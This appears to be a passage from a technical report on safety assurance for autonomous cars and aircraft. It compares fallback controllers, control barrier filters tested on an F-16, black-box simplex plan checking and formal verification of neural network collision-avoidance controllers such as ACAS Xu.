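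The simple detector uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser beams. It draws a line between the points where neighbouring beams land. The line stays nearly level over flat ground and turns sharply upward where an object begins. If the slope changes by more than a set threshold, the detector reports an obstacle. The rule is simple enough for engineers to work out which objects it must find.

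An object is certain to be found if two neighbouring beams hit it. At range R, with beams at most δ degrees apart, this requires each side of a flat-faced object to be at least

2δR × π/180.

With beams 1 degree apart, detection of an object 0.5 m across is guaranteed only within 14 m. The vehicle must be able to stop within that distance, so a car that reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at no more than 7.4 m/s. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, the range grows to 72 m and the speed limit to 20 m/s. A proof can use a bound like this directly because it gives the object size and distance at which a miss is impossible under the stated conditions.

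The safety software then compares the two detectors' results. If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the network's results don't cover, and the obstacle is in the landing path or could end up there, the air taxi stops and hovers. Otherwise the network keeps control. This lets the system use the network's better perception of the scene, and a miss by the network alone doesn't lead to a collision.

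The guarantee fails if the laser light does not return to the sensor. Bansal and colleagues assume a shorter range in bad weather and exclude surfaces that are unusually absorbent or transparent. If both detectors use the same LiDAR, a fault in it disables both. The simple detector also cannot find a person behind a parked van, so a car that used it would still have to pass the van at 3.9 m/s.

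## When does a fallback controller get in the way, and what are the alternatives?

A fallback controller can be right every time it intervenes and still prevent the vehicle from doing its job. Kouskoulas and colleagues warned about this interference in 2021. They did not report how often it happens, but the concern led APL to start a project that tried to prove the learned controller safe directly.

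### A parked van in a narrow street

Suppose a parked van blocks one side of a narrow street. A car behind it has to drive 20 m, partly in the oncoming lane, to pass the van and return to its own side. An oncoming driver has stopped 30 m ahead to let the car through. The front of the car is 3 m short of the oncoming lane.

The planner accelerates at 2 m/s², so the pass would take about 4.5 s. The fallback can brake at 4 m/s² and has two plans, which are to stop before entering the oncoming lane or to finish the pass. Its model lets the other driver set off at any moment and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Ignoring the time between checks, this happens:

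1. The planner pulls out. The car can still stop within the 3 m, so the fallback does nothing.
2. After 1.4 s the car has moved 2 m and is travelling at 2.8 m/s, so it needs the last metre to stop. Finishing the pass would take another 3.1 s, in which the other car could cover 14 m. There are only 10 m to spare, so the fallback brakes.
3. The car stops with its nose at the edge of the oncoming lane. The fallback blocks every command to go forward, and the planner's cheapest remaining option is to reverse 3 m and line up again.
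4. The car is back where it started, the costs are the same as before, and the planner pulls out again.

This continues until the other driver stops waiting and drives on. Neither controller is faulty. The planner predicts that a driver who has stopped will wait, but the fallback's proof cannot rely on a prediction. If engineers lowered the assumed acceleration to 2 m/s², the other car could cover only 9.4 m in step 2 and the fallback would allow the pass, but the proof would not cover a driver who accelerates faster than that.

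The repetition is easier to fix. The planner has no record of the fallback's interventions, so engineers could add a penalty for any manoeuvre that the fallback has just stopped, much as APL fed its controller's outputs into the scores of ACAS X. The car would then wait behind the van instead of repeating the manoeuvre, but it would still not get past. The cautious model causes this delay, which also affects ordinary driving, as Pek and Althoff's drives around Munich showed.

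### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A safety filter, like those tested on cars, avoids the outright switch of a simplex design by changing the primary's command as little as possible. Its control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. Write u for the command and ḣ for the rate at which h changes under that command. The filter allows only commands for which

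ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where x is the vehicle's state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. If α(h) is γh for some constant γ, the margin can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), and it never becomes negative.

Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the primary controller's command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit formula for that command, so the flight computer doesn't have to search for it.

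For the car and the wall, a suitable h is the distance left over after stopping, d − v²/(2b). When the car accelerates at a, this changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

The table compares the filter with a switching fallback for a car travelling at 10 m/s whose brakes provide 4 m/s² and whose planner wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². It uses γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to spare after stopping | Acceleration with a switching fallback | Acceleration with the filter |
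|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 5 m | 2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

The filter intervenes more gently than the switching fallback, but also earlier. A planner set to hold 10 m/s would have to slow down once it had less than 10 m to spare, when the switching fallback would not yet intervene. Raising γ to 10 reduces that distance to 1 m but makes the braking almost as abrupt as with a switch.

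The theorem that Molnar and colleagues use also puts no limit on the size of commands, but real brakes and control surfaces have limits. This isn't a problem in the car example, because full braking always satisfies the condition. For an aircraft, it is much harder to find a barrier function whose condition the available controls can always satisfy. Molnar and colleagues combined collision avoidance with keeping the aircraft inside a geofence, and tested the result only in simulation.

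### Flight tests on an F-16

The best evidence from a large vehicle comes from VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomy software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

They did not solve the least-change problem, because the usual calculation requires the slope of the barrier function in every state variable, which is expensive for an aircraft. Their software instead simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. It takes h as the smallest margin to any limit during the turn, and also requires the turn to finish within a set time. The aircraft then receives the mixture

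(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the backup matters. When βh is 3, the backup command has a weight of 5%. At 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight, and at the limit only the backup command is used.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, with a pilot aboard who tried to break the limits. In one test the software had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 ft. The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them while the pilot kept partial control. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. The software banked the jet until it was parallel to the fence and held it there for about 25 s against hard roll commands. The last test combined the fence, an altitude floor and a g limit, and the pilot repeatedly tried to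 break them for ten minutes.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the measured load exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The software limited only the commanded load, and the real controls responded in a more complex way than the model assumed. Even if the team had picked the tests at random, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19% at the 95% confidence level.

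Singletary and colleagues discuss several other limitations. The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down because control switched rapidly between the pilot and the backup. The software also intervened rather far from the floor, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. All the limits were fixed in advance, and avoiding other aircraft is future work.

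Mixing commands may work less well for a car than for an aircraft near a fence. If the planner steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture of the two commands sends the car straight at it. The theorem still holds in the model because the backup has full control at the boundary, but the car would swerve late. In the narrow street, a least-change filter would bring the car gently to rest at the edge of the lane, but it would still not get the car past the van if it used the same model of the other driver.

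### Keeping a checked plan from the previous step

Black-box simplex doesn't need a proved fallback controller at all. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let both the primary and the backup controller be unverified, and check each backup plan during operation. At every step:

1. The primary proposes one command.
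2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and ends in a state that is safe forever, such as a standstill.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If the model has uncertainty, the checker computes every state that the system could reach.
4. If the sequence passes, the system stores it and carries out the primary's command. Otherwise it carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

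If the system starts with a safe sequence, it always has one afterward, by the same induction as in APL's controller and in Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories. The checker has to be correct, but the backup can be a neural network that sometimes produces bad plans. If the checker runs out of time, the stored plan takes over. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the primary always keeps control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan, and the checker always accepts it, though real backups and checkers are unlikely to meet the last two conditions.

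A backup that plans afresh each time can find manoeuvres that are missing from a fixed library like APL's. In the narrow street, it could plan to stop and reverse out of the oncoming lane. About 1.9 s after pulling out, the car is 0.6 m into the lane and could be out again in 3.5 s, including a second to change gear. The other car would cover at most 18 m in that time and would need almost 25 m to reach it. From the 1.9 s mark, finishing the pass is also safe, because only 2.6 s of it remain. The car can therefore get past the van without engineers weakening the model, provided nothing has pulled up behind it. Engineers could also add the reversing plan to a fixed library, but only if they thought of it in advance.

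Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation. Twelve robots had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The checker rejected the primary controller's plan ten times, and the robots came no closer than 1.724 units. In the aircraft tests, the backup used neural networks that were trained to imitate ACAS Xu and designed for two aircraft. When three F-16s flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 ft of each other. With the checker, which required 1,500 ft of separation, the minimum was 1,602 ft. With four aircraft, the minimum was 5,342 ft using the networks alone and 1,600 ft using the checked system, so the checked system disturbed the planned routes much less. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming no closer than 1,500.5 ft.

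These are good demonstrations of the logic, but a single system commanded every robot and aircraft in them, so no vehicle had an independent driver who might do something unexpected. The F-16 checks also used a single simulated path with no sensor error.

The drawback is the computation required. The robot checks took about 2 milliseconds, even with uncertainty. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute backup plan for fifteen aircraft would take about 16 seconds on one processor, but the system chooses a new command every 2 seconds. Splitting the work across fifteen processors would cut the checking time to about 1.1 seconds. The checker also relies on an accurate model of the vehicle, as APL's proofs do.

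### Proving the learned controller itself

If engineers could prove that the primary controller never makes a dangerous choice, the fallback would have nothing to override. Most attempts at such a proof have used the neural networks for ACAS Xu, the uncrewed version of ACAS X. *Reluplex* explains that these networks were developed because the original table of scores needed over 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics. The 45 small networks that approximate the table need less than 3 MB.

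Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the intruder and both aircraft's speeds, and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for weak or strong turns to the left or right. It contains 300 ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Once a solver fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits the problem into cases only when it has to, and its search never went more than about 70 splits deep.

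The team checked ten properties. Under stated conditions, none of the 42 networks tested reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and close. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold in 41 networks. Checking this took more than four days of computing in total, and the solver ran out of time on four other networks. A third property failed because one network's advice differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain that network.

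These properties concern one output at one moment, whereas a collision results from a series of decisions and the motion between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most work on these networks has this limitation. They analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion by dividing the states into small cells and working backwards from collisions. Where the proof failed, they refined the cells until they found collisions in the original system, which shows that a network can pass many sensible checks and still cause a collision.

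### Checking only the states that matter

APL's project used safeable states to connect the safety of single decisions to the safety of whole encounters. Any action is acceptable in a safeable state, so the network's choice there needs no check. If the network also chooses a safe action in every critical state, the aircraft never reaches an unsafe state.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this on a simplified two-dimensional game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship. The ownship can accelerate slightly harder and has to avoid the intruder without changing altitude more than necessary. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, trained by trial and error.

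The team divided the states into 23.2 million small cubes, of which only 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. For each critical cube, a solver checked whether the network's acceleration was safe at every point. Only 21,400 of them, about 12%, passed, and the solver found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest. In random trials, only 9.9% of encounters reached a critical cube, so ordinary testing would mostly have missed the problem. Safeability made the check feasible, and the check proved that this network was not safe.

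Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reused the ACAS X climb and descent proofs of Jeannin and colleagues. They derived from the proofs a formula for the advisories allowed in each state, then checked whether a network's choice satisfies the formula in every state in the safe region. If so, the original theorem applies to the network for encounters of any length.

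Of eight networks for vertical advisories, one for each previous advisory, two passed the checks against an intruder in level flight, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe states. In one example, the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min when the network orders a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 s later. The checks left out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two networks that had passed also had counterexamples.

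Teuber and colleagues also checked networks for adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another. Each check took between 47 and 300 s and either proved the network safe or listed all its unsafe states. Of these network proofs, this one comes closest to a road vehicle, but it assumes that the front car drives at constant speed.

### How large a network can these methods handle?

The largest network about which Teuber and colleagues proved a result had 270 ReLUs. They report that other recent proofs about a network's whole input range covered networks with up to about 100 ReLUs, and that earlier proofs of unlimited-time safety in similar settings covered networks with no more than 30.

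The annual competition for verification software includes much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists problems ranging from the ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. But the problems for the classifier cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images, not every image a camera might take.

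For a car, the main difficulty is stating what to prove. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so "the intruder is close and directly ahead" can be written as inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities over pixels that mean "a child is about to step out". One of the competition's problems avoids this with a second network that generates road images from five numbers, one of which is the distance to a vehicle ahead. The verifier then checks whether the distance the first network estimates from the image matches the one used to generate it. This reduces the problem to five inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

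Retraining also invalidates the proof, so a controller that learns continually would need a new proof after every update. APL's team found a way to adjust a network's weights that guarantees the right output, but only on a finite set of examples.

### Which one suits a car?

A checked backup plan seems the best fit for traffic, because a car can end almost any plan by stopping, and a planner that searches for a new escape each time can handle different obstacles, such as a van or a cyclist. The evidence comes mostly from Pek and Althoff's BMW experiments, which followed the same principle. Mehmood and colleagues mention a car only as a hypothetical example that pulls over and stops.

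The barrier filters on Sahin and colleagues' full-size car and on the F-16 were tested only against fixed limits, with no other traffic. A filter is therefore a good candidate for keeping a car in its lane, where abrupt takeovers would be most annoying, and an engineer could pair it with a backup plan for traffic. Proofs about the network itself are most useful for small components with measured inputs, such as a cruise controller.

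All three still require someone to decide what other drivers may do. If the waiting driver in the narrow street could accelerate at 5 m/s², as a quick electric car can, the reversing plan would fail its check too, and the car would stay behind the van.
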